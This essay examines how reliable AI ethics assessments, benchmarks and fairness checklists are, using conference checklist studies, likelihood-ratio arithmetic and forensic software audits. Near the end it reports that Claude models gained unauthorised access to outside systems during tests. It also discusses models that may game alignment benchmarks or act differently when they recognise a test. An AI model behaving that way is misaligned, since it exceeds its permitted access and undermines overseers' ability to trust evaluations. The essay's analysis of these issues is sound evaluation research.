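Tests of language models have similar problems, often in a worse form, because a developer may want a single score for something as broad as "bias". A benchmark is a set of test items and a method of scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, even by a generous standard that counted authors' own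 arguments that their design captured what users wanted. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are not precise to the decimal, but the overall pattern would hold even with fairly large errors.

This review examined what the papers reported, but researchers can also investigate validity by looking at the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their results should agree to some extent, and should agree less with the results of benchmarks for something else. The first property is convergent validity and the second is discriminant validity, both of which appear in the table above.

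Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that didn't separate the models well or had formatting problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Rankings on different bias benchmarks often correlated weakly, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. A benchmark's results for gender bias tended to resemble its results for racial bias more than they resembled another benchmark's results for gender bias. The results therefore seemed to depend more on the design of the test than on the kind of bias it was supposed to detect.

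BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, contains questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might wrongly answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, but a better score may mean that the new model is better at reasoning and no less biased.

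The problem of base rates also arises in another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair. A model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, given details such as race, sex, age and education. The benchmark uses a selection-rate metric, which compares how often the model predicts a high income for each group. Because actual incomes differ between groups, a model with more accurate information about those differences may show a larger gap and get a worse fairness score. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on this benchmark correlated more strongly with their rankings on knowledge benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, and that the correlation with knowledge was negative.

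The scoring method can also have a large effect. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using another language model as the judge predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to such judges, which have to pass the same tests of validity as any other measuring instrument.

Bias may be several largely unrelated things, in which case good tests of each would correlate weakly. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the bias benchmarks are badly made. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. For someone choosing a model, a good result on one bias benchmark is weak evidence about any other kind of bias, whether the benchmarks are flawed or they measure different things.

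### The value choice inside a diagnosis

The gap in selection rates between Groups A and B, like the earlier 12-point gap between men and women, is a problem only if fairness requires similar rates. The finding of "no disparity" in error rates also assumes a view of fairness, in which equally qualified people should have equal chances and inequalities in how people became qualified are for others to address. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Jacobs and Wallach argue that most disputes over fairness metrics are disputes over what fairness is. Equal precision means that a score has the same meaning for everyone, while equal error rates mean that mistakes fall equally on each group. Choosing between them is a value judgment, which the user makes before the software computes anything.

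A diagnostic tool that recommends no action still isn't neutral, because its result depends on the measure chosen. Turning a whole principle into a number also requires choices. In *Measuring adherence to AI ethics*, Pokholkova, Boch and colleagues (2024) gathered experts to propose measurable features of transparency in AI credit scoring. Their method combines these features in a weighted sum, so whoever sets the weights decides how much of one feature can make up for the lack of another.

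The people making these choices may have an interest in the result. Morley and colleagues warn that the potential for objective criticism is easily lost when practitioners set the parameters of their own fairness diagnosis. The hiring company could truthfully announce that its system has equal true and false positive rates and leave out the ratio of 0.61.

Defenders of measurement can make the strong reply that a stated metric at least exposes the choice to challenge. A recruiter who sorts CVs by instinct also makes errors that fall more heavily on some groups, and also trades one kind of fairness for another, but nobody can see the trade. Jacobs and Wallach recommend formal measurement largely because it forces people to state assumptions that others can then test. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica published its data, Northpointe answered with a different metric, and researchers then worked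 out exactly why the two conflicted. Without numbers, the two sides could have gone on accusing each other of bias indefinitely.

But Jacobs and Wallach also warn that expressing a dispute about values in mathematics can hide it from the people the system affects most. A rejected applicant who reads that the "true positive rates are equal" is unlikely to ask about precision, and can't compute it without the counts. The reply therefore works much better if the company publishes those counts as well as its chosen metric. Eight numbers would be enough here: how many qualified and unqualified applicants each group had, and how many of each the system selected. Anyone could then calculate all four metrics and argue for a different one, although they would still need the CVs to check whether the recruiters were right about who was qualified.

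## Who answers the questions, and how carefully

Most AI ethics tools get their evidence from the people who built or run the system. Portegies and colleagues found that the 87 tools they analysed relied on self-assessment, and they question how objective and complete the results can be. Developers are still worth asking because they know things that an outsider might need weeks to find out. At the hiring company, for example, they know that the system learned from the company's own past decisions.

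Developers often gain from a good result. Suppose a product manager has to complete a checklist a week before launch, and one question is whether the team has compared the system's results for men and women. A "no" could delay the launch. The manager could lie, but it would be easier to count a quick look at a few CVs as a comparison, or to assume that a colleague had made one. These errors all favour the company, so they won't cancel out if the checklist has more questions or more of the same team answer it. The incentive also makes some answers more credible than others. If the manager reports a 12-point gap, it is probably real, because reporting it goes against the manager's interest. A report of no gap is much less credible unless somebody else can check it.

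Companies seldom publish completed assessments, so the best evidence on how carefully people answer comes from academic conferences, many of which require authors to complete a checklist with each paper. Authors usually have less at stake than a company with a product to sell, so companies may well answer less carefully.

### The checklists at EMNLP 2025

In the largest study, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the checklists of 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The main track had 1,809 of these papers, and the other 1,405 were in "Findings", a second track for papers with narrower contributions or less exhaustive evaluations. Each checklist has 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 responses.

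The checklist has five parts. The first contains two questions for everyone, on the limitations and the potential risks of the work. The other four begin with an opening question, such as whether the authors used human annotators (people paid to label data, for instance), followed by more detailed ones. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" (not applicable), and the opening question determines what else they must provide:

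| Opening question | Detailed question | What the authors must add |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The section of the paper with the information |
| Yes | No | A reason, or the missing information |
| Yes | N/A | Nothing |
| No or N/A | No or N/A (a "yes" would be a contradiction) | Nothing |

Authors can answer "no" without admitting misconduct. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for EMNLP and related conferences, tells them that a "no" is "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification and is not grounds for rejection. However, it warns that it may reject without review any submission that systematically omits section references or justifications.

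In the main track, 57.8% of answers were "yes", 11.3% "no" and 30.9% "N/A". Authors answered "yes" much more often to questions about reproducibility, such as whether they had described their experimental setup, than to questions about risks or human participants. Jinnath and Zhao report that the "yes" rate was more than 3.5 times lower for the part on human participants than for the rest, and conclude that authors neglect ethics. But this comparison treats "N/A" the same as "no". A paper that used no annotators can't truthfully report how it recruited and paid them, so the low rate may mostly reflect how few papers used annotators. A fairer comparison would include only the papers that used them.

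### Short answers, contradictions and risks

The main-track authors gave 2,074 "no" answers that required a justification. They left 213 justifications blank and wrote one to ten words for another 721. Jinnath and Zhao report the combined share as 44.9% and describe these justifications as poor or in bad faith.

The blank ones, about a tenth of the total, do break the rule, but many of the short ones may not. In their appendix, Jinnath and Zhao give "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, but it has only eight words, so their method would classify it as inadequate. They acknowledge that a ten-word justification could be good. A longer one can also be poor. In their published *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025), Garg, Prasad and colleagues justified two "no" answers, one about licences and one about intended use, with the same two sentences, stating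 that the material is publicly available on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that they cited its creators. This passes the word count but gives neither the licence nor the intended use.

Contradictions are better evidence of carelessness, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong. Jinnath and Zhao found that 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%) had at least one "yes" under an opening question that the authors had declined. In Findings, the rate was 18.1%. The abstract gives the share of all checklists with contradictions as 6%, but the rates for the two tracks imply about 17% for all 3,214 papers, and no calculation in the paper leads to 6%. The 15.5% figure is the one to use, provided it is described as the share of main-track papers with at least one contradiction, not the share of individual answers. Software errors in reading the forms can't explain many of the contradictions,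 since a manual check of 2,911 items from 71 papers found only three errors.

Some of the contradictions probably come from confusing questions. Of the 281 papers, 171 had a contradiction in the part about "scientific artifacts" (code, datasets and models). An author who thinks of an artifact as something the team built might answer that the paper has none, and then truthfully answer that it cites the creators of a dataset.

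Jinnath and Zhao also complain that authors cite the same few sections of their papers for many different questions, which makes the answers hard to verify. However, ACL Rolling Review explicitly allows this and says it is likely for the questions about a dataset's citation and licence. More seriously, some authors who answered "yes" to the question about risks cited a section that discussed only technical limitations. Jinnath and Zhao did not measure how often this happened and left the quality of the "yes" answers to future work, so their results could understate or overstate the problem.

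Jinnath and Zhao claim that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. The question was "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" The answer was "no" for only 223 main-track papers (12%), so most of the 53% seem to have answered "N/A". A "no" means that the paper doesn't discuss risks. Its authors may have thought the risks too remote to include, or they may not have thought about them at all. Jinnath and Zhao instead describe those who answered "no" as claiming that their work carries no risks.

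"N/A" comes closer to a dismissal, but ACL Rolling Review's guidance makes it a reasonable answer for some papers. The guidance expects many papers to be foundational research without a particular application, and encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to an application. Garg and colleagues, whose paper is about evaluating AI-generated peer reviews, answered "N/A" and left the explanation blank, as the rules allow. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* is about practitioners who believe that ethics review does not apply to their work, so some of these answers are surely thoughtless. The checklists can't show how many. They show only that about half of the papers did not report a discussion of risks.

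### What higher acceptance rates can mean

EMNLP published checklists only for accepted papers. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, also had data on rejected submissions, so they could examine whether papers with good-looking checklists were more likely to be accepted. They analysed 10,405 anonymous submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. These submissions used an older checklist about reproducibility, with items such as the running time of the experiments and the number of parameters in each model. It had no ethics questions, but researchers filled it in for their own papers, and reviewers could see the answers.

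Submissions with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, but the differences for single answers were small. On average, the acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate for submissions that answered "yes" to a question and 0.7 points below it for those that answered "no".

The link between "yes" answers and acceptance does not show that answering "yes" gets papers accepted. Well-organised authors may both write better papers and report more details. The checklist may have reminded some authors to add information that reviewers wanted, as its makers hoped. Reviewers may also have been influenced by the answers. The type of paper matters too, because the items suit some research better than others. In the track that covered linguistic theory and cognitive modelling, about a third of all answers were "N/A".

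Magnusson and colleagues also found 848 submissions (8.2%) that gave the same answer to every item, and in 664 of these the answer was "yes". The all-"yes" group had an acceptance rate 3 to 10 points below average, depending on the conference, although the trend would predict a high one. They suspect that many of these authors rushed through a compulsory form, and that reviewers judged the paper rather than the checklist answers. This is plausible, but another possible reason is that one item asks about describing newly collected data. Authors who honestly answered "yes" to every item must have collected new data, and submissions with new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 points lower than the others. The all-"yes" group could therefore include honest authors whose kind of paper did worse in review.

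Checking the answers directly is more informative. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, a large machine learning conference, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide their code. The share fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked, so more than a quarter of the claims did not hold up. The authors may not have lied, since comments on the later NLP checklists show that some authors answered "yes" because they planned to release their code if the paper was accepted. Still, readers who trusted the answers would have overestimated how much code was available.

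### Ethics washing and convenient choices

Ethics washing means displaying ethical activity to look responsible or to put off regulation. The hiring company would be doing this if it published a completed assessment to persuade a regulator that no new rules were necessary, with no intention of acting on the answers. Leaving a box blank is different, because an author who does so is making little effort to impress anyone.

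A completed form is poor evidence of ethics washing, because the definition depends on the purpose, and a sincere company and a cynical one could submit identical answers. Better evidence is what the company does with an unwelcome result, and whether it lets outsiders see enough to judge. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) cites researchers who call red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, "security theatre", after a review found that non-disclosure agreements generally hide how it is done. Consultation can also be for show. A summary of *Putting AI ethics to work* by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns of "participation washing", a risk when a company focuses on who takes part and ignores who has the power to decide.

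A company can also pick the tool or definition that gives the most convenient result, a practice sometimes called ethics shopping. The hiring company could choose the quickest framework, or report only the fairness metric that makes its system look best, and everything it published would still be true. The best protection is to commit publicly to a tool and a metric before seeing any results. If the company later found a good reason to change them, it would have to explain that reason publicly.

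### Answers written by language models

People have often taken a detailed, relevant answer as a sign that somebody thought about the question. That is a much less safe assumption now that language models can write such answers in seconds. *ConfReady* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reads a paper and drafts answers to the ACL checklist. On 93 long papers from the 2023 ACL conference, the tool's answers matched those of the papers' authors between 73% and 82% of the time, depending on the model and setup.

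Accuracy in Galarnyk and colleagues' study means agreement with the papers' authors, who may be wrong. The models did worst on a question about whether the paper reported the number of parameters, the total computing budget and the equipment used. They often answered "no" unless all three were there, while the authors typically answered "yes" and cited a section without saying what was in it. Some of the models' answers to this question may have been right but marked wrong.

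Simeonova (2026) avoided this problem in the bachelor's thesis *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers* by comparing a model's answers with those of five human annotators instead of the authors'. Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed the NeurIPS checklist for 80 papers without seeing the authors' answers. It matched the annotators 85% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model did best on objective items. Stronger models would probably do better, but "correct" is harder to define for a question about social impacts than for one about error bars.

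Models can also check answers that people have written. At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors an assistant based on GPT-4 that compared their checklist with their paper and suggested improvements (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). Authors volunteered 234 papers. Of the 78 survey responses, over 70% rated the assistant useful, and 35 described specific changes the authors would make. Inaccuracy was the most common complaint, raised by 20 of the 52 people who described problems. GPT-4 is now very old, so these complaints are weak evidence about current models.

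Goldberg and colleagues also found a more worrying problem for automated enforcement. When they used AI to rewrite the justifications, the assistant became significantly more lenient, even though the papers had not improved. A checker that reads only the paper, as Simeonova's did, at least prevents this kind of cheating.

Suppose the hiring company gives a model all its project documents and has it complete ALTAI. The answer about recruiters relying too much on the scores might be accurate, and better than the product manager's own. It would be useful as documentation, but it would not show that anybody at the company had thought about the issue, so it would not support even the weakest of the five claims, that the team considered it. ACL Rolling Review describes its checklist as "a point of reflection for the authors", and a model can't do that reflecting for them. ConfReady requires authors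 to review every answer before they export the checklist, which helps only if they read the answers critically.

A model can be more useful as a participant in a discussion. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops in which 54 people, in teams, listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks. Half of the teams had help from an AI tool based on GPT-4.1. For a chatbot companion, the teams with AI produced 48% more ideas. Raters scored these ideas as more plausible and easier to apply, but not more creative overall. For a system that allocates kidneys for transplant, the teams with AI again produced more ideas, but of similar quality. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI.

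Only three teams worked on the chatbot with AI and three without, so the difference could partly reflect who was on each team. The participants were also volunteers with no product to launch. Even so, one said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said", and company teams are often short of time. People in the AI-assisted chatbot teams ended up less anxious and more willing to recommend the chatbot to friends or family, although their teams had listed more risks. One explained that the process showed how hard engineers were trying to reduce the risks. The chatbot was hypothetical and nobody had reduced any risks, so this is a small example of an assessment reassuring the people who carry it out without changing the system.

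### Remedies and the evidence for them

Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for justifications, a ban on blank ones, and closer scrutiny by reviewers when authors don't discuss risks. They also suggest that when authors decline an opening question, the form should disable the detailed questions under it.

Banning blank answers would be easy and would at least enforce the existing rule. A minimum word count is less promising, because a language model can meet any word count with little effort from the author. In its report on the checklist assistant, NeurIPS found that when authors changed an answer between submissions, they more than doubled its length over half the time. Some of them probably added useful detail, but the result also shows how readily people write more when a form or a model prompts them to.

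Disabling questions would eliminate the contradictions but not necessarily correct the errors behind them. ACL Rolling Review notes that most NLP research uses artifacts, so if authors say they used none but then say they cited the artifacts' creators, the first answer is probably the wrong one. Disabling the later question would keep that answer and discard the right one. It would be better to point out the conflict and let the authors decide which answer to change.

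Publishing the completed checklists has a stronger rationale. Magnusson and colleagues recommended it as a way to add accountability, and ACL Rolling Review, in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), hopes that authors will think more carefully if they know others will see their answers. The evidence is mixed. ACL 2023 had already published its checklists, and among 1,975 of its papers, Galarnyk and colleagues found 114 with blank checklists and 34 with none. But only 23 (1.2%) had "yes" for every answer, compared with 6.4% of the submissions from 2020 and 2021. That comparison is weak, because the later checklist had different questions and the later sample included only accepted papers.

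EMNLP 2025 is also an imperfect test, because some authors may have completed their checklists before they knew the answers would be public. The announcement came in June and addressed authors planning to commit papers to the conference, which happens after review. Publishing the answers could also make authors more defensive, since an honest "no" now stays attached to the paper permanently.

Outside checking has the best support, because it is the only one of these remedies that has directly exposed false answers, as it did with the code at NeurIPS 2019. It also takes the most work. Jinnath and Zhao doubt that reviewers have time to follow every reference to a section, and in Magnusson and colleagues' data, 23% of reviewers said the checklist was not useful for evaluating the submission. Checking only the most important claims would reduce the work. The organisers of NAACL 2022, an NLP conference,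 verified code for authors who requested it and awarded a badge, but only 24.3% of papers took part, and authors with something to hide could choose not to.

Checking a company's answers is harder than checking those submitted with a conference paper. The conference reviewer has the paper, but most of the evidence about a hiring system is in the company's own records. An outside checker would need access to those records and the right to choose which answers to test. The form can make checking easier by requiring the figures behind a "yes", which the checker can then compare with the records.

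## What a clean result shows

Suppose the hiring company completes its assessment, an outside checker confirms the answers, and nobody flags a problem. Whether the manager can justifiably conclude that the system has no problem depends on how often the assessment would come out clean for a system that had one. Medicine has standard measures for this, and they work for any test that either flags something or doesn't.

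### Sensitivity, specificity and what is left after a pass

The sensitivity of an assessment is the share of systems with a problem that it flags. Its specificity is the share of systems without the problem that it passes. Neither figure means much alone, because a tool that flagged every system would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Reliability is how consistently different assessors, or repeated assessments, reach the same result.

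In an illustration with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious ethical problem, and an assessment has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| Clean | 120 | 560 | 680 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Before the assessment, a randomly chosen system had a 30% chance of having a serious problem. A clean result lowers that chance to 17.6% (120 out of 680), and a flag raises it to 56% (180 out of 320). The assessment is therefore informative, but a clean result doesn't rule out a serious problem.

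Now suppose careless or strategic answers cut the sensitivity to 30%. The assessment misses 210 of the 300 problems instead of 120, and 770 systems get a clean result. The chance of a problem after a clean result is then 210 out of 770, or 27.3%, only slightly lower than it was before the assessment.

This calculation keeps the specificity at 80%, but teams that hide real problems would probably hide some false alarms too. If they hid half of each, the specificity would rise to 90%. A clean result would then leave a 25% chance of a problem (210 of 840), while a flag would still mean a 56% chance (90 of 160). Strategic answers can therefore make clean results much less informative without reducing how informative flags are.

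The same results follow from likelihood ratios, which separate what the assessment contributes from what people knew beforehand. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of getting it if there is a problem, divided by the probability of getting it if there isn't. Multiplying the odds of a problem before the assessment by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

$$\text{LR}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}} \qquad \text{LR}_{\text{flag}} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

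In the original example, the odds start at 300 to 700, or 0.429. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which reduces the odds to 0.214, or a probability of 17.6%. A flag has a ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3, which raises them to 1.29, or 56%. With sensitivity at 30% and specificity at 80%, the ratio for a clean result is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, which again gives a probability of 27.3%. A ratio of 1 would mean the result carried no information.

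The chance that a system has a serious problem after a clean result also depends on how common such problems are. If 60% of systems had one, a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 would leave a 43% chance of a problem. If only 5% did, it would leave a 2.6% chance. A regulator who knows that CV-screening systems often discriminate should therefore be less reassured by a clean result for one of them than by the same result for a spellchecker.

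A second clean result would halve the odds again, to about a 10% chance in the original example, but only if the two assessments' errors were independent. A team that completes two checklists from the same documents will probably miss the same problems both times.

### Finding nothing in the wrong place

An assessment can also find nothing because nobody looked where the problem was. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. In July the company disclosed three such incidents, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

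That search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident. Even a scan that caught every incident in the transcripts it covered would have missed this one.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is a much better clean result than the first, partly because it covered far more transcripts and partly because finding the four known incidents again tested its sensitivity. That test was very rough, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. People who have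 studied four incidents may also design a search that finds those better than it finds other kinds.

In the same way, even a perfect comparison of men with women would probably not reveal that the hiring system penalises men who took career breaks.

### Whether assessors agree

Reliability is the easiest of these quantities to measure, because it only requires two or more people to assess the same material separately. How much they agree varies a lot with what they have to judge.

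In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored what developers and others had reported about the social impacts of AI models. On 390 judgments that two people made independently, they agreed exactly 85.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 for reports published with a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. This agreement is fairly good, but judging a report is easier than judging whether a system has a problem.

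In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 when larger disagreements counted proportionally more. If each control had one correct score, at least one assessor was wrong in every disagreement, so at least 20% of all the scores were wrong.

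They disagreed mostly where a document described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, without separate evidence that anyone enforced it. The hiring company's assessors could easily disagree in the same way. One might give full marks for a written policy that recruiters review rejected CVs, while the other might want a record of the reviews. Rules about what counts as evidence would probably prevent many of these disagreements.

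Such rules would help much less with the disagreements in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three experts rated AI responses in mental health safety tests. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement among the raters and measurement error. Agreement was lowest on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where alpha was −0.203, worse than chance. The study attributes the disagreement to the experts' different clinical frameworks, not to carelessness, and finds that it was concentrated on the highest-stakes items.

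These studies used different materials and statistics, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, people seem to agree more about what a document contains than about whether a system's behaviour is acceptable, and ethics assessments usually need both kinds of judgment. Agreement also doesn't show that the assessors are right. If both compare only men with women, they could agree perfectly and still miss the penalty for career breaks.

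### Why missed problems are hard to count

To measure sensitivity, researchers need systems that they already know have problems. Morley and colleagues complained in 2021 that AI ethics tools set standards for judging other people's practices without being empirically evaluated themselves. Silva's and Qiang's teams later compared what different tools covered, how long they took and what users thought of them. Neither team tested the tools on systems with known problems, so their comparisons provide no figures to replace the invented 60% and 80%.

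Organisations have more reason to investigate the systems an assessment flags than the ones it passes. In the example, investigators who followed up all 320 flags would find 180 serious problems, but they would not know whether the assessment had missed 12 or 120. To find out, they would have to examine a random sample of the systems that passed much more thoroughly than the original assessment did. A sample of 100 would contain about 18 systems with a serious problem.

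Even a thorough investigation needs agreement about what counts as a problem. Suppose a tool flags 30 of 100 hiring systems because their selection rates differ too much between groups. One panel of experts believes fairness requires similar selection rates, and it finds a problem in 40 systems, including all 30 the tool flagged. By this panel's standard, the tool has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 100%, and a clean result lowers the chance of a problem from 40% to 14%.

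Another panel believes that fairness requires similar error rates. By that standard, only 20 of the 100 systems have a problem. The tool flagged 6 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80, so its sensitivity is now 30% and its specificity 70%. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore 1, which means the chance of a problem is still 20% after the assessment. A clean result is worthless to this panel but useful to the other, even though the tool and the systems are the same. The tool's construct validity has not been established, and more data about its performance won't establish it until people settle which concept of fairness the tool is supposed to measure.

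Researchers can partly get around this by planting faults that nearly everyone would condemn. For example, they could train a hiring system to reject anyone with a career break, then give it to several teams of assessors without mentioning the fault. The share of teams that found the fault would estimate the assessment's sensitivity to that fault. It would show little about subtler problems, or about how the assessors would behave if the system belonged to their own employer.

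### DNA software that passed its audits

Forensic laboratories have an advantage over AI ethics assessors because they can mix DNA from known people and check whether software identifies them correctly. Even so, audits of this software show that a clean result can rest on weak evidence.

Probabilistic genotyping software helps to determine whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample from a crime scene, often one that contains DNA from several people. It outputs a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample with how well it fits the hypothesis that the suspect did not. STRmix, one of the two leading products, has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide, according to its creators. A laboratory must complete its own validation study before using such software in casework.

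Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared five of these studies with ASB 018, a standard that the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. They treat the validation studies as audits. From the standard and its accompanying factsheet, they worked out what a good study was meant to do. It should:

- test the software together with the analyst who operates it
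- use samples like those in the laboratory's real cases
- set expectations for acceptable performance in advance
- use the results to establish which kinds of sample the software should not analyse
- document enough for outsiders to check the work

All five studies fell short of these aims. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can seriously distort the result. In one New York City study, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several of the software's false negatives occurred in such cases. But when the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories measured sensitivity and specificity, they gave the software the true number, which an analyst on a real case wouldn't know.

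Three of the five reports gave no sign that the laboratory had designed tests for mixtures of relatives' DNA, which are common in casework and more likely to produce false positives. Sample sizes varied widely, and nobody justified them. Maryland used a single sample to test whether repeated runs on a four-person mixture gave consistent results.

The laboratories also judged the results generously. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software performed "as expected", but it had not stated what it expected. An earlier New York study described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". None of the five laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample. Some relied on trained analysts to notice mistakes but had not tested whether analysts would notice them.

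Yet Jin and colleagues found that all five studies could count as compliant, because the standard requires so little. Laboratories must "address" accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, and "consider" the effect of getting the number of contributors wrong. The definition of validation mentions "predetermined specifications", but the standard doesn't require laboratories to write any down. Test samples must represent the range of cases the laboratory intends to analyse, but the laboratory doesn't have to state that range, so an outsider can't check whether the samples represent it.

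The qualification "could count as" matters because one researcher judged compliance and chose the most permissive reading wherever the standard was ambiguous, to find out what it allows. A stricter assessor might have failed some of the studies. Only the Maryland report claims compliance, three of the others predate the standard, and the fifth doesn't mention it. Two members of the team frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence. The five reports were the only ones in the public repository that the team searched. All are on STRmix, which 91 American laboratories use, so the sample is small.

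The software may still be accurate, but on a permissive reading, passing is very weak evidence of a good study, because a poor one could pass just as easily. This matters in court because one federal court, in *U.S. v. Anderson*, counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results. In two other cases, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits established by the laboratory's own validation. That protection depends on laboratories setting such limits, which they were meant to do under the standard but were not required to do.

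### A conclusion that was probably right

A poor assessment can also reach a true conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

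This last doubt is about sensitivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's limited capabilities alone put the chance that it is dangerous at 2%, and that the assessment would pass every safe model and nine out of ten dangerous ones. A clean result would lower the chance from 2% to 1.8%. The project's manager could truthfully report a low risk after a long assessment, and readers would naturally credit the assessment, although almost all the reassurance came from what people already knew about the model's limited capabilities. That reassurance would disappear as models became more capable, even if the assessment kept coming out clean.

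The review was itself limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could veto publication or redact any part. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

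METR had much more access when it later reviewed a different part of the report, on the risks of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risks were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a possibility that a reader who saw only the words "low risk" would miss.

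Better access can't fully solve the problem, because there is no agreed way to tell which models are dangerous. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

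### How results expire

A clean result applies to a particular system, in a particular use, at a particular time. Morley and colleagues warn that practitioners often treat an ethics tool as a one-off test to complete for compliance and then forget. A team could write ethics into the business case and, by the time it launches the system, have coded it out again. They recommend assessing a system in at least three phases:

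1. *Validation* asks whether the team is developing the right system.
2. *Verification* asks whether the team is developing it in the right way.
3. *Evaluation* asks whether the system is still operating in the right way after launch, and whether it needs revision.

(Forensic laboratories use "validation" differently, for testing a method before they use it in casework.)

For the hiring company, validation would include asking whether a system trained on past hiring decisions should score CVs at all. Verification would include examining those decisions for bias and comparing the system's results across groups before launch. Evaluation would repeat the comparison on real applicants. A clean result in one phase can't replace checks in the others, because the company could carefully build a scoring system it should not have built, or launch a good one that gets worse as the applicants change.

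Updates are the most obvious reason a result expires. In the earlier example, a clean result left a 17.6% chance of a serious problem. If each update had a 5% chance of introducing a serious problem into a system that had none, and updates never fixed existing problems, the chance would be about 33% after four updates, higher than the 30% before the assessment.

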